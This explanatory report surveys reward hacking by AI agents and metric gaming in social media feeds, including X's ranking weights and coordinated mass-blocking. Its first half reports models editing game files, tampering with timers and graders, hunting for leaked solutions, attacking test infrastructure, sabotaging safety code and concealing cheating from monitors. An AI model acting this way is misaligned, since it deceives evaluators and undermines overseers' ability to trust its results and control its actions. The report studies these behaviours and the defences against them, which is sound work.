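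Critics object that the prompt asked for a win and did not forbid editing files. If the goal is to win by any available means, o1-preview did what the researchers asked, like a speedrunner in a category that allows glitches. But someone who asks for a win at chess nearly always means a win by legal moves, and few people would think to forbid tampering with the board.

The choice of opponent is a bigger limitation. No language model could have beaten Stockfish honestly, so the 37 percent figure applies to o1-preview's behavior when honest play is hopeless, and is weak evidence of how often the model would cheat at a task it could do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also point out that the study covers a single toy setting.

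### When the agent can see the scorer

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025), METR reported similar behaviour on more practical tasks, such as making a program run faster. Some agents altered the timer so that a slow program appeared fast. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports that o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also inspected the grader while it was running, or replaced parts of its code.

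METR found exploits in 39 of o3's 128 runs (30 percent) on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in only 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7 percent) on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. On some RE-Bench tasks, every run contained an exploit. METR thought the rates probably differed because agents could see the whole scoring function in RE-Bench.

An example from Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues shows why a visible scorer might have this effect. They gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet several short tasks, including summarising an article whose file was empty. The model read the scoring code, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary in the correct format. Without the scoring code, the model would have had to guess whether an invented summary would pass.

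RE-Bench and HCAST differ in other ways too, so we can't tell from METR's comparison how much of the gap comes from agents being able to see the scorer. A better test would give agents the same tasks with and without access to the scorer.

METR also tried changing the instructions. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Instruction added to the task | Runs with reward hacking |
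|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to keep to the approach that the task's author had in mind | 95% |
| "Please do not cheat" | 80% |
| The same request, with "reward hack" in place of "cheat" | 70% |
| The work will support Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

The increase in cheating from 80 to 95 percent when the instruction asked for the intended methods may be due to chance. All the rates are multiples of 5 percent, which suggests about 20 runs per instruction. If so, the rates represent 16 and 19 runs, and a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. The true rate behind the 80 percent could be anywhere from about 56 to 94 percent. None of the instructions in the table came close to stopping the behaviour.

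More specific instructions seem to work better. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models to avoid the particular exploit that each task allowed, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. Exploit rates fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. The rates fell almost to zero in a task about recording sales, but much less in programming tasks. A developer has to know the exploit in advance to write such an instruction. The wording also matters. *Quickly assessing reward hacking-like behavior in LLMs*, a small study with four scenarios, found that its results were highly sensitive to changes in the prompt.

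### What reasoning training adds

The chess study suggested that reasoning models cheat more readily than other models, but the models it tested differed in many ways besides reasoning. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four more closely matched pairs of models. The second model in each pair was the first with further training, which included reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly in mathematics and programming.

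The researchers tested the models in eight settings. In one, a model had to reach a sales quota and could do so only by recording invalid sales. In another, it played a customer service agent and was supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work. They measured how much more often it left out the link when the customer was rude. Each programming problem included one test with a wrong expected answer, so any program that passed every test was incorrect.

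In all four pairs, the model with more reasoning training exploited its task more often, at a rate 32 to 170 percent higher than the other model's. The increase was smallest in a pair where the model with less reasoning training had already learned from other models' written reasoning. On average, rates rose by 301 percent in the coding settings and 43 percent in the others.

This is good evidence that something in the additional training raises exploit rates, though it doesn't identify what. The models may have learned exploits that earned reward in training, or a general way of reasoning that makes exploits easier to find. Some of the increase also reflects greater ability, since the earlier models sometimes didn't get far enough in a complicated task to be able to cheat.

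*Reward Hacking Benchmark* found a much larger difference between two DeepSeek models that share their design and initial training. DeepSeek-V3, which was then trained mainly on examples of good answers, had an exploit rate of 0.6 percent, while R1-Zero, which was then trained only by reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9 percent. Each of the 13 models tested attempted 40 separate task instances and 35 longer chains of tasks. The gap between the DeepSeek models is too large to be chance, but their training diverged right after that shared stage, so the comparison can't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

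Giving a finished model more time to reason has a weaker effect. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models at both low and high reasoning effort, and all six exploited tasks more often overall at high effort. However, the margins of error overlapped for three of the models, and every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced the rate.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

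The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models cheat more. According to Rogero's review, a report from the coding-tool company Cursor found that they do, except among OpenAI's GPT models. *ImpossibleBench*, which gives models programming tests they can pass only by cheating, found the same trend except among Claude models. *SpecBench* found that stronger models cheated less. METR reported in June 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more on its software tasks than any other public model, so much that METR did not trust the results as a measure of the model's ability.

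The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, where a model must find a hidden string of characters by breaking into a simulated system. The rules limit which systems it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tried to break the rules at least once, but more capable models did not consistently try more or less often. AISI concluded that the details of a model's training matter a great deal, not just its ability.

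In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks that includes a 25-scenario test of reward hacking. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8 percent, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash the highest, 62.8 percent. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both had 4.1 percent, and xAI's Grok 4.7 had 50.9 percent. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Some of the most capable models had the lowest rates, so high ability doesn't make frequent cheating inevitable.

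Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 has an 11 percent chance of cheating on CheatBench, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, which is almost three times Gray Swan's figure. That is still the lowest rate in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'*, which lists 39 percent for Muse Spark 1.3, 75 percent for Gemini and 78 percent for Grok. In both tests, Claude is among the models that cheat least and Grok and Gemini are among those that cheat most, so the broad ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

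Some of the conflict may come from task difficulty. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* has harder versions of its tasks, which require more honest work but offer the same opportunities to cheat. All 13 models had higher exploit rates on the harder versions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 0 to 1.8 percent, too small a change to mean much alone, and R1-Zero went from 13.9 to 22.3 percent. A more capable model may therefore cheat less on a given task because it can do the work, but cheat as much as its predecessor when given harder ones. Studies that compare models only on the same tasks would not detect this.

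### Keeping the scorer out of reach

Lenat protected Eurisko's code from the program's own rules, and testers can similarly protect scoring code from language-model agents. They can keep the scoring code and answers where the agent can neither read nor change them, and grade its work on a separate system after the agent has finished.

Hao Wang and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built an agent to attack the scoring of eight well-known benchmarks. Buntz reports that it scored 100 percent, or close to it, on six of them without solving a single task. It also scored about 98 percent on GAIA and 73 percent on OSWorld. The Berkeley team traces the problem to poor isolation between the agent and the scorer. Because this agent was designed to cheat, its scores don't measure how often ordinary models do so, but they show that a high score on these benchmarks was possible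 without any of the skills they were meant to measure.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* measured how isolation affects the rate at which agents exploit the grading. Its ordinary version keeps some grading files in the agent's workspace, as many public tests do. The hardened version limits which files the agent can read, protects the files used in grading, checks each step and varies intermediate results at random. It cut the exploit rate by 88 percent, from 6.5 to 0.8 percent, while the share of tasks completed correctly hardly changed (from 83.2 to 82.8 percent). Restricting file access alone cut exploits by 37 percent, which is more direct evidence than METR's that visible grading files encourage cheating. Combining stricter checks with protected grading files cut them by 42 percent.

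Agents can also find answers online. NIST, the US standards agency, found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a challenge from Cybench, a set of 40 cybersecurity tasks, using a solution it had found on the internet. But some tasks require internet access, and an agent that writes software usually needs to run some tests to check its work.

Isolating agents can make their cheating fail without stopping them from trying. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave nine models 20 hard programming problems from large open-source projects, with three runs per problem. Later versions of the projects already contained solutions, so Gui removed those versions from the agents' computers and cut off internet access. The agents could read files but not change them.

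Nearly every model still looked for the published solution. The models usually tried to solve each problem honestly first and started searching when they got stuck. They looked for later versions in the project's history, then in the raw storage behind that history, and finally across the rest of the disk. The two problems that prompted no search were among the easier ones. Some of the searches may have been innocent, since programmers often look at other software installed on a computer, and Gui accepts this explanation for one of the problems. Gui believes the models learned to search in training environments that leaked the answers, which is plausible, but the study did not train any models to test it.

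Claude Opus 4.8 was the exception, as Gui judged none of its searches to be cheating. But according to Rogero, Cursor had another model review 731 of Opus 4.8's runs on a programming benchmark, and the reviewer judged that 63 percent of the successful ones had retrieved a known solution. The two studies define cheating differently. Gui counts routine browsing of a project's full history as honest work, even if it turns up a later fix. The runs also took place in different environments, and not cheating in a sealed environment is weak evidence of what a model does where answers are available.

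The agent may also attack the barrier itself. AISI once made a test impossible to solve by setting it up incorrectly. The model wrote and ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. It obtained nothing, but AISI says the attempt could have worked against less secure systems. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the AI-sharing platform Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on tests.

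A well-protected scorer can still have a gap in its metric. The circling boat in CoastRunners would have earned the same score if the scoring code had run on a separate, secure computer. An agent can also pass visible tests without access to the scorer by writing the expected answers into its program. A common remedy is to grade the program on extra tests that the agent never sees. In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested this as a way to detect reward hacking in programming tasks and found that it added very little to asking another language model to review the work. The reviewing model was highly effective, but only in unambiguous cases.

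Asking the agent whether it cheated is less reliable. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either. Developers can use a second model to check that reasoning for signs of cheating, but Rogero warns that if they also train the agent on the results, it may learn to hide its reasoning and keep cheating.

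### How a learned exploit spreads, and inoculation prompting

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to behave badly in ways that training had never rewarded. They gave the model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic programming tasks where those methods worked. The model then cooperated with malicious users, for instance, and when asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code in 12 percent of runs.

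Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A likely explanation is that, in the text a language model first learns from, people who cheat on tests also tend to lie and break other rules, so the model comes to associate these behaviours. When reinforcement learning makes cheating more likely, it adjusts numbers inside the model that also affect many other behaviours. Some of these adjustments make the model act more like the sort of character who cheats and who might also sabotage code.

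Inoculation prompting is meant to keep a model that learns to exploit tests from misbehaving more widely. During training, developers add a line to the model's instructions saying that exploiting the tests is acceptable for this task. The model still learns to exploit them, but doing so no longer goes against its instructions, so training is less likely to make it dishonest in general. Developers remove the line when they deploy the model. In the Anthropic experiments, this reduced the wider misconduct by 75 to 90 percent, even though the model cheated on more than 99 percent of its training tasks.

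*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced the main result with a different model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Jose and Stastny trained it on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. They measured misconduct with ten evaluations, one of which gave the model a chance to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. In five training runs without inoculation, the models that learned to cheat had average misconduct scores between 0.25 and 0.36. With inoculation, scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

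Jose and Stastny also tested whether a model could learn in advance that reward hacking is acceptable, so that developers wouldn't need the extra line. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find faults in tests. One article retold the story of OpenAI's boat with a happy ending. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended it in debate. But when it learned to cheat, its misconduct scores were between 0.37 and 0.55, higher than in any of the runs without the documents. A model's statements about reward hacking are therefore a poor guide to how learning to do it will change the model.

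Another attempt to reproduce the Anthropic results was less successful. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at AISI, trained several openly available models on programming problems. The models learned to cheat consistently, but *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment* describes their wider misconduct as inconsistent. Instructing the models to cheat produced the most misconduct on average, whereas inoculation should reduce it. In the discussion below the report, the team agreed that misconduct was too rare and the margins of error too wide to say much about inoculation.

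Inoculation can also leave misconduct that appears only under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for them. When the model had been trained on its own answers, it behaved well on unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly, if the instruction was absent. With the instruction, 11.6 percent of its answers to those questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent when it had been trained on another model's answers.

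In another of their experiments, the trigger didn't have to match the training instruction. They trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under an instruction that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The resulting model gave misaligned answers even when they told it to be a direct, honest assistant, but the original model did not when given the same instruction. A developer who tests an inoculated model only with ordinary questions could miss this behavior.

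These experiments trained models on fixed sets of answers, whereas the Anthropic study used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes out its reasoning and learns from its own attempts. Dubiński and colleagues found that training models on their own answers made hidden misconduct less common in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The effect may therefore be smaller in the kind of training where developers use inoculation, but these results do not suggest that it would disappear.

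## How a social media feed scores posts

Unlike a game-playing agent, a feed ranking system scores posts that other people have made. The system behind the For You feed on X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest to examine. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) notes that X is the only major social network that publishes parts of its ranking code.

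Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) explains that Facebook's feed also infers people's interests from the posts they like, comment on and watch, along with thousands of other signals. In October 2026 Meta began letting users type what they want to see more or less of.

### From a few thousand posts to 35

The notes that X (2026) published with its code in May describe what happens when somebody opens the For You feed.

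1. *Gather candidates.* One program collects recent posts from accounts the user follows. Another, called Phoenix, searches everyone else's posts. It turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, and picks the posts whose numbers best match the user's.
2. *Remove ineligible posts*, such as duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.
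3. *Predict.* For each remaining post, Phoenix estimates the probability that this user will like it, reply to it, repost it, report it, and so on. The notes list 15 such actions.
4. *Multiply and add.* The scoring code multiplies each probability by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
5. *Adjust* the total, for instance to stop one author from filling the feed.
6. *Sort* the posts by score and keep the highest.
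7. *Check again* for deleted posts, spam and violence.

If p₁, p₂ and so on are the predicted probabilities and w₁, w₂ and so on are the weights, the fourth step computes

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.

X's feed is intended to show people relevant posts. Its metric, which X calls a relevance score, is a weighted sum of the actions they might take on a post.

According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an analysis of the code that X released in August 2026, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts, selects 50 and shows 35. The other 15 are spares, because the last check removes some posts.

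Phoenix's ranking model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted the code from Grok-1, a language model released by Elon Musk's company xAI. The ranking model takes in a record of what the user has liked, replied to and shared, and outputs probabilities rather than text. It scores each candidate post without information about the others, so X can store the scores for three minutes and reuse them if the user refreshes the feed.

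The adjustments do depend on the rest of the list. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the code multiplies the score of any post from an account the user doesn't follow by 0.75. Replies and reposts from followed accounts get the same discount. If several posts by one author are in the running, the code multiplies the score of the best one by 1 and each later one by

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ,

where k is the number of that author's posts already ahead of it. The second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third about 44 percent. Another rule can lift one little-seen post by a small account to around the fifteenth place. A post with a negative total goes below every post with a positive one.

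### The weights in 2023 and 2026

Twitter first published ranking code in March 2023. The system that Fortune (2023) describes worked in broadly the same way as the 2026 version. It gathered tweets, scored them with a machine-learning model and filtered them. But the 2023 version depended on inputs that engineers had designed by hand. In *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*, helloai counts hundreds of these inputs. X says the 2026 version has none, because the transformer works directly from the user's history.

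Twitter's 2023 weights heavily favoured replies. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* describes a version in which a like counted for half as much as a repost, and a reply for 27 times as much as a repost. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, which makes a reply worth 27 likes instead of 27 reposts. The two probably differ because Twitter changed the file soon after releasing it, as the Knight First Amendment Institute points out. A report had a weight of about −369.

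X announced the new system's code on 20 January 2026, as PPC Land (2026) reported, and updated it on 15 May. These releases included the formula but not the weights. The code that Mintlify reproduces has names such as REPORT_WEIGHT in place of the numbers, which were in a file that X left out.

Antipov (2026) reports in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Russian for "Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like") that X added the working weights on 13 August. Foreground Digital's *X published the real rules of reach* (2026) lists the weights, and *A Like Is Worth 0.5* gives the same values for those it discusses.

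| Predicted action | Weight, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting, or sharing by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking | 0.4 |
| Viewing, per second | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Marking "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting | −234 |

Antipov's title is arithmetically correct, since the weight for copying a link (20) is 40 times the weight for a like (0.5), but it is easy to misread. According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect how often people perform each action as well as how much X values it. Suppose a user has a 4 percent chance of liking a typical post and a 0.1 percent chance of copying its link. Liking and copying then each contribute 0.02 to the score (0.04 × 0.5 and 0.001 × 20).

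People made a similar mistake when they divided 234 by 0.5 and claimed that one report cancels 468 likes. The formula uses the chance that this particular viewer will report or like the post, not the number of reports or likes it has received. Coordinated reports might still affect a post through moderation or the model's training.

X has changed some weights since August. Peter Mick, an X user who tracks the weights by reading each release with the help of Claude, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by a release in late November or soon after, the weight for a like had risen to 0.708 and the weight for "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72. The weight for a report was still −234. The "not interested" weight had first moved to −47.52 and then to −52.272, each time growing by exactly 10 percent, which suggests somebody at X is raising the penalty in round steps. People still seem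 to decide how much each action counts, even though the transformer may have replaced the hand-designed inputs.

### A liked post and a provocative one

Take two posts that compete for a place in somebody's feed, and ignore every action except likes and replies. The user has a 20 percent chance of liking the first post, perhaps a friend's holiday photograph, and a 1 percent chance of replying. With the August weights it scores

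0.20 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5 = 0.15.

The second post is a provocative remark about politics. The user has only a 5 percent chance of liking it but a 6 percent chance of replying:

0.05 × 0.5 + 0.06 × 5 = 0.325.

The provocative post scores more than twice as much, and nearly all of its score comes from replies. The formula doesn't weight angry replies separately. Someone who writes "this is disgraceful" and scrolls on adds to the evidence that they reply to such posts, just as a delighted reader would. This is a gap in the metric, because a reply can mean the user wishes the post had never appeared. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) covers a Stanford-led study that found X's feed treats outrage as interest.

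The negative weights are meant to catch posts like this. If there is one chance in a thousand that the user will report the provocative post, its score drops to

0.325 − 0.001 × 234 = 0.091,

and the photograph comes first. The two posts tie when the chance of a report is about 1 in 1,340. A chance of about 1 in 250 that the user will mark the post "not interested" would have the same effect. But the correction depends on people using these buttons. If the model has learned that a user argues with such posts and never reports or dismisses them, the provocative post stays on top.

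The older weights were more favourable to provocation. With 0.5 for a like, 13.5 for a reply and −369 for a report, the photograph would score 0.235 and the provocative post 0.466, even with the same chance of a report. (This assumes that both systems would make the same predictions.)

Other parts of the 2026 code can reverse the order again. When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for their original posts. If both posts came from people who follow the viewer and whom the viewer follows back, the photograph would score 0.30 and the provocative post 0.991 after the deduction for a possible report. Viewing time could matter just as much. If the model predicts it in plain seconds, the weight of 0.004 per second means that a minute spent reading an argument adds 0.24, more than the photograph's whole score in the first calculation.

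### YouTube replaces clicks with watch time

YouTube switched its recommendation metric from clicks to watch time in 2012 because of a similar gap. A misleading title or picture can win a click for a video that nobody wants to watch. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016), by Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin, says that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that people don't finish, and that watch time captures engagement better.

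Their ranking model learns from past occasions on which YouTube showed somebody a video. An occasion without a click counts once. An occasion with a click counts in proportion to how long the person watched. The model then estimates

total time watched ÷ number of showings without a click,

which is close to the average watch time per showing as long as clicks are rare.

Suppose YouTube shows each of two videos 100 times. The first has an honest title and gets 5 clicks, and each of those viewers watches for 8 minutes. The second has a misleading title and gets 10 clicks, but each viewer leaves after a minute. The misleading video scores higher if YouTube counts clicks. The new measure divides the total minutes watched by the number of times the video was shown but not clicked, so the misleading video scores 10 ÷ 90, or about 0.11, and the honest one scores 40 ÷ 95, or about 0.42.

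Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube vice-president of engineering, recalled in a 2021 blog post that views fell by 20 percent as soon as the company made the change. We would expect a drop if many of the earlier clicks had gone to videos that people soon abandoned, though we can't tell from the drop alone how many had. Anyone who still judged the system by views would have considered the new version a failure.

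Watch time is also an imperfect measure, because people can spend an hour watching something and regret it. YouTube later began surveying viewers about videos they had watched and giving more weight to time they considered well spent. Each new measure was closer to what YouTube wanted but harder to collect, because YouTube can record every click but only a small share of viewers answer surveys.

X has also been moving towards viewing time. In October 2026 Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long a person will spend on a post, and a search model trained to find posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* points out that an outrageous claim or a deliberately suspenseful story can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can. X hasn't disclosed how much influence the new models have.

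### What the published code leaves out

In the example of the two posts, the weights came from X but the probabilities were invented. Phoenix predicts the real ones, and they can matter more than the weights. If it predicted a 2 percent chance of a reply to the provocative post instead of 6 percent, the same scoring code would give the post 0.125, which is below the photograph's score, even with no chance of a report.

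A reader of the code can't check those predictions. In May, X released a small, two-layer trained version of Phoenix that lets people run the steps themselves, but a different model ranks the live feed. X also hasn't published the user behaviour records that the live model learned from.

Some kinds of bias are harder to find in X's January 2026 code than they were in 2023. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Wiedemann considers the new code less transparent than it looks. He says earlier versions directly revealed preferences for Musk's posts and measurements that favoured Republican posts over Democratic ones. If the new model had learned a similar preference from its data, that preference would be spread across the model's parameters and would not appear in any line of code.

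Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the August release leaves out the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks X's rules. X's reason is that spammers could use the code to get around these systems. The concern is reasonable, but the omission hides part of the filtering, which can remove a post whatever its score. X let outside specialists review the code before the release, and it is testing a page where some users can see the labels that limit their own posts.

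X may not be using every rule it publishes. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that push people to reply, and a rule that leaves predicted replies out when ranking those posts. Mick found that one last switch for the rule was missing from the public code. He thinks the rule is probably active, since X now looks up the labels for the top 200 candidates each time it builds a feed, but he can't confirm it. The weights are equally hard to verify from outside, because X can change the live settings from the published values at any time.

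### The next action or the user's future

X's formula estimates how a user will respond to one post, but not how the post might affect the user's later visits. A long-horizon recommender trained by reinforcement learning can include such effects if it counts engagement on later visits as reward, discounted by a factor γ.

A one-step system and a long-horizon system can choose different posts. Suppose one post would earn 0.30 today and have no later effect. Another would earn 0.20 today, but it would get the user interested in a long-running dispute and add 0.02 to each of the next ten visits. The one-step system picks the first post. With γ close to 1, the long-horizon system picks the second, which earns almost 0.40 in total.

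A long-horizon system can gain by changing what its users want, which is called user tampering. A one-step system may also change what users want, and may later learn from the resulting behaviour, but its formula gives a post no extra points for causing that change.

People can account for longer-term effects when they set the weights. Covington and colleagues write that YouTube constantly tuned its ranking objective with live experiments. If a company keeps whichever weights bring users back more often, it is optimising for future visits, even though the program scores posts only by the next action. When Musk announced the October changes, he also posted a chart of the total time people spend on X each day.

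Several platforms have reported using reinforcement learning. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes how YouTube used it to train a system that picks candidate videos from a collection of millions. The reward for each recommendation included what the user did over the next four to ten hours, so it covered more than one click but far less than the months over which a user's tastes might change.

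*Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system with a longer-term goal at the Chinese video app Kuaishou. The system learns to shorten the time until users next open the app, added up over many visits. Facebook engineers reported in 2018 that they used reinforcement learning to decide when to send notifications, which is a different task from ranking the feed.

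X's public code includes a "multi-armed bandit", which is off by default. It shows little-seen posts to learn by trial and error how often people like them. It learns only about the posts and doesn't plan for a user's later visits. The rest of the published scoring code makes one-step predictions. X has not published how it trains the live version of Phoenix.

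## How publishers and coordinated accounts exploit feed scores

Most people who try to influence a feed's scores want their own posts to reach more readers, but some want to bury other people's posts. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking code was listed in the main public catalogue of software flaws because it allowed this second kind of manipulation.

### A vulnerability record for Twitter's code

Twitter had published the code on 31 March. The next day, an Argentine developer complained on GitHub, where the code was hosted, that groups of accounts could damage another account's reputation and leave its owner no recourse. MITRE, the nonprofit that maintains the CVE catalogue, then gave the problem an identifier, according to CyberScoop's *Twitter’s recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds*. MITRE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023) describes accounts that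 coordinate to unfollow, mute, block and report a target, which lowers the target's reputation score.

The weak point was Twitter's code for collecting negative signals about each account. Mysk, a pair of app developers whom mjtsai quotes in *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* (2023), counted five such signals: blocks, mutes, abuse reports, spam reports and unfollows. In *Twitter Algorithm Review*, the blogger pashanomics says this code feeds into a reputation score based on PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. PageRank gives an account a high rank if other highly ranked accounts connect to it.

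An attack was possible because these signals counted towards a reputation score that affected the target in everyone's feed. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* explains that clicking "not interested", by contrast, hid an author only from that user's own feed, for about five months, and did not count towards any general score. A group therefore couldn't use it to hide someone from users outside the group.

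INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29218* (2023), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as 7.5 out of 10, or high. NVD, the US government's vulnerability database, lists the inputs to the standard formula that produces this score. According to these inputs, an attacker can work over the internet with little difficulty, no special privileges and no action by the victim. The attack doesn't expose or alter data, but it does "high" damage to availability. Ease of attack contributes about 3.9 to the score and damage about 3.6.

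The damage rating looks too severe. High damage to availability normally means that a service stops working, whereas targets of this attack could still post but reached fewer people. If we change the damage to "low", the same formula gives 5.3, a medium rating.

The record also states that people exploited the flaw in March and April 2023, but there is little public evidence of this. One Twitter user wrote that botnets and "activist armies" were suppressing accounts this way, but did not measure how far anyone's reach had fallen. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment to MITRE's record, listing exploitation as "none". If there were attacks in March, nearly all of them happened before outsiders could read the code, so the attackers must have found the method by guesswork or trial and error.

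In June 2023 MITRE marked the record as disputed and added Twitter's reply that letting users mute, block and report accounts, and letting those actions affect ranking, was "a conscious design decision".

Twitter can reasonably argue that this was not a bug, because the code correctly applied its rule that an account should rank lower if many people mute or block it. The rule treated mutes and blocks as signs that people had come across an account and disliked it, but the code did not check whether those people had seen its posts or acted on their own. The problem can be a vulnerability without being a bug, since security records cover design flaws as well as programming mistakes.

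Two facts could change this classification. According to pashanomics, a correctly built PageRank should give little weight to blocks from low-ranked bots, although the blogger couldn't confirm that Twitter's version did so. If Twitter's engineers intended this protection and the code failed to provide it, the code had a bug. The company's reply also refers to users, but a botnet's accounts are not users in the ordinary sense. A block from an account created for the attack is false information about how readers feel, which fits Everitt and colleagues' description of input tampering.

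The Twitter user who complained about botnets suggested to Musk that only mutes, blocks and reports from verified accounts should count. Someone attacking with a thousand accounts would then need to have them all verified, but Twitter would also lose honest signals from unverified users. Musk asked who was behind the botnets and offered a million-dollar bounty "if convicted".

### Asking for replies

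Engagement bait is a post that asks for a reaction to gain reach. A typical example on LinkedIn asks readers to comment "Yes". Such a post inflates the predicted chance of a reply in a weighted sum like X's.

Suppose a user has a 2 percent chance of liking such a post and an 8 percent chance of replying. With X's August 2026 weights, and ignoring other actions, it scores

0.02 × 0.5 + 0.08 × 5 = 0.41.

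The holiday photograph in the earlier example scored 0.15. The bait scores much higher, although a one-word reply takes almost no effort and shows little interest in the post.

Some LinkedIn users have helped other people's posts in the same way, by replying "commenting for reach" under them (Mollman, 2023, *‘Even an emoji is better’*). The posts were often about jobs and layoffs, and the users commented because LinkedIn's ranking takes the number of comments into account. They meant to be kind, but their comments gave LinkedIn no information about who would want to read the posts.

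Platforms have responded by reducing the rewards for engagement bait. If X is already applying its new label for posts that push people to reply, the post in the example loses its reply points and drops from 0.41 to 0.01. Mick found that X has similar labels for posts that push people to share or click, and that a post with the reply label now gets the click label too. X also shares revenue with some users, and Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X updates its engagement bait detection* that X uses Grok to remove accounts from that programme if they solicit engagement. According to Search Engine Land, LinkedIn announced in March 2026 that it would show fewer "comment Yes" posts.

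### Trading comments and buying likes

Publishers who can't persuade strangers to comment can trade comments with each other. Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar (2024), in *Influencer Cartels*, studied nine groups on the messaging app Telegram whose members did this for their Instagram posts. Before submitting a post, a member had to like and write meaningful comments on at least the last five posts from other members. A program enforced this rule. Members submitted 220,893 different posts, so the rule required more than a million comments.

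These comments inflate a post's reach as well as its comment count. Instagram gives more exposure to posts with high engagement, and it is more likely to show people a post if someone they follow has commented on it. A comment from a vegan cook can therefore bring a steakhouse advertisement to the cook's vegan followers.

Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar measured this mismatch by comparing what the author of a post and the people commenting on it usually posted about. A language model turned each person's hashtags into a list of numbers, and the researchers calculated how similar two people's lists were. They compared group members with ordinary commenters and with randomly chosen users. The value of a group comment, as a share of an ordinary one, is then

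(group similarity − random similarity) ÷ (ordinary similarity − random similarity).

For example, if the three similarities were 0.42, 0.40 and 0.60, a group comment would be worth 0.02 ÷ 0.20, or 10 percent of an ordinary one. In the six groups that accepted posts on any topic, the real figure was between 3 and 18 percent. In the three groups limited to subjects such as fitness, or travel and food, it was between 60 and 85 percent.

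This is a rough estimate because shared interests are only a proxy for what an advertiser gains, but it does show that some reciprocal groups are more harmful than others. A fitness group may show posts to people who want them, and Hinnosaar and Hinnosaar argue that such a group can leave readers and advertisers better off. After joining, members received more likes and comments on their posts, but apart from the obligatory comments, the study can't show how much of the increase the groups caused.

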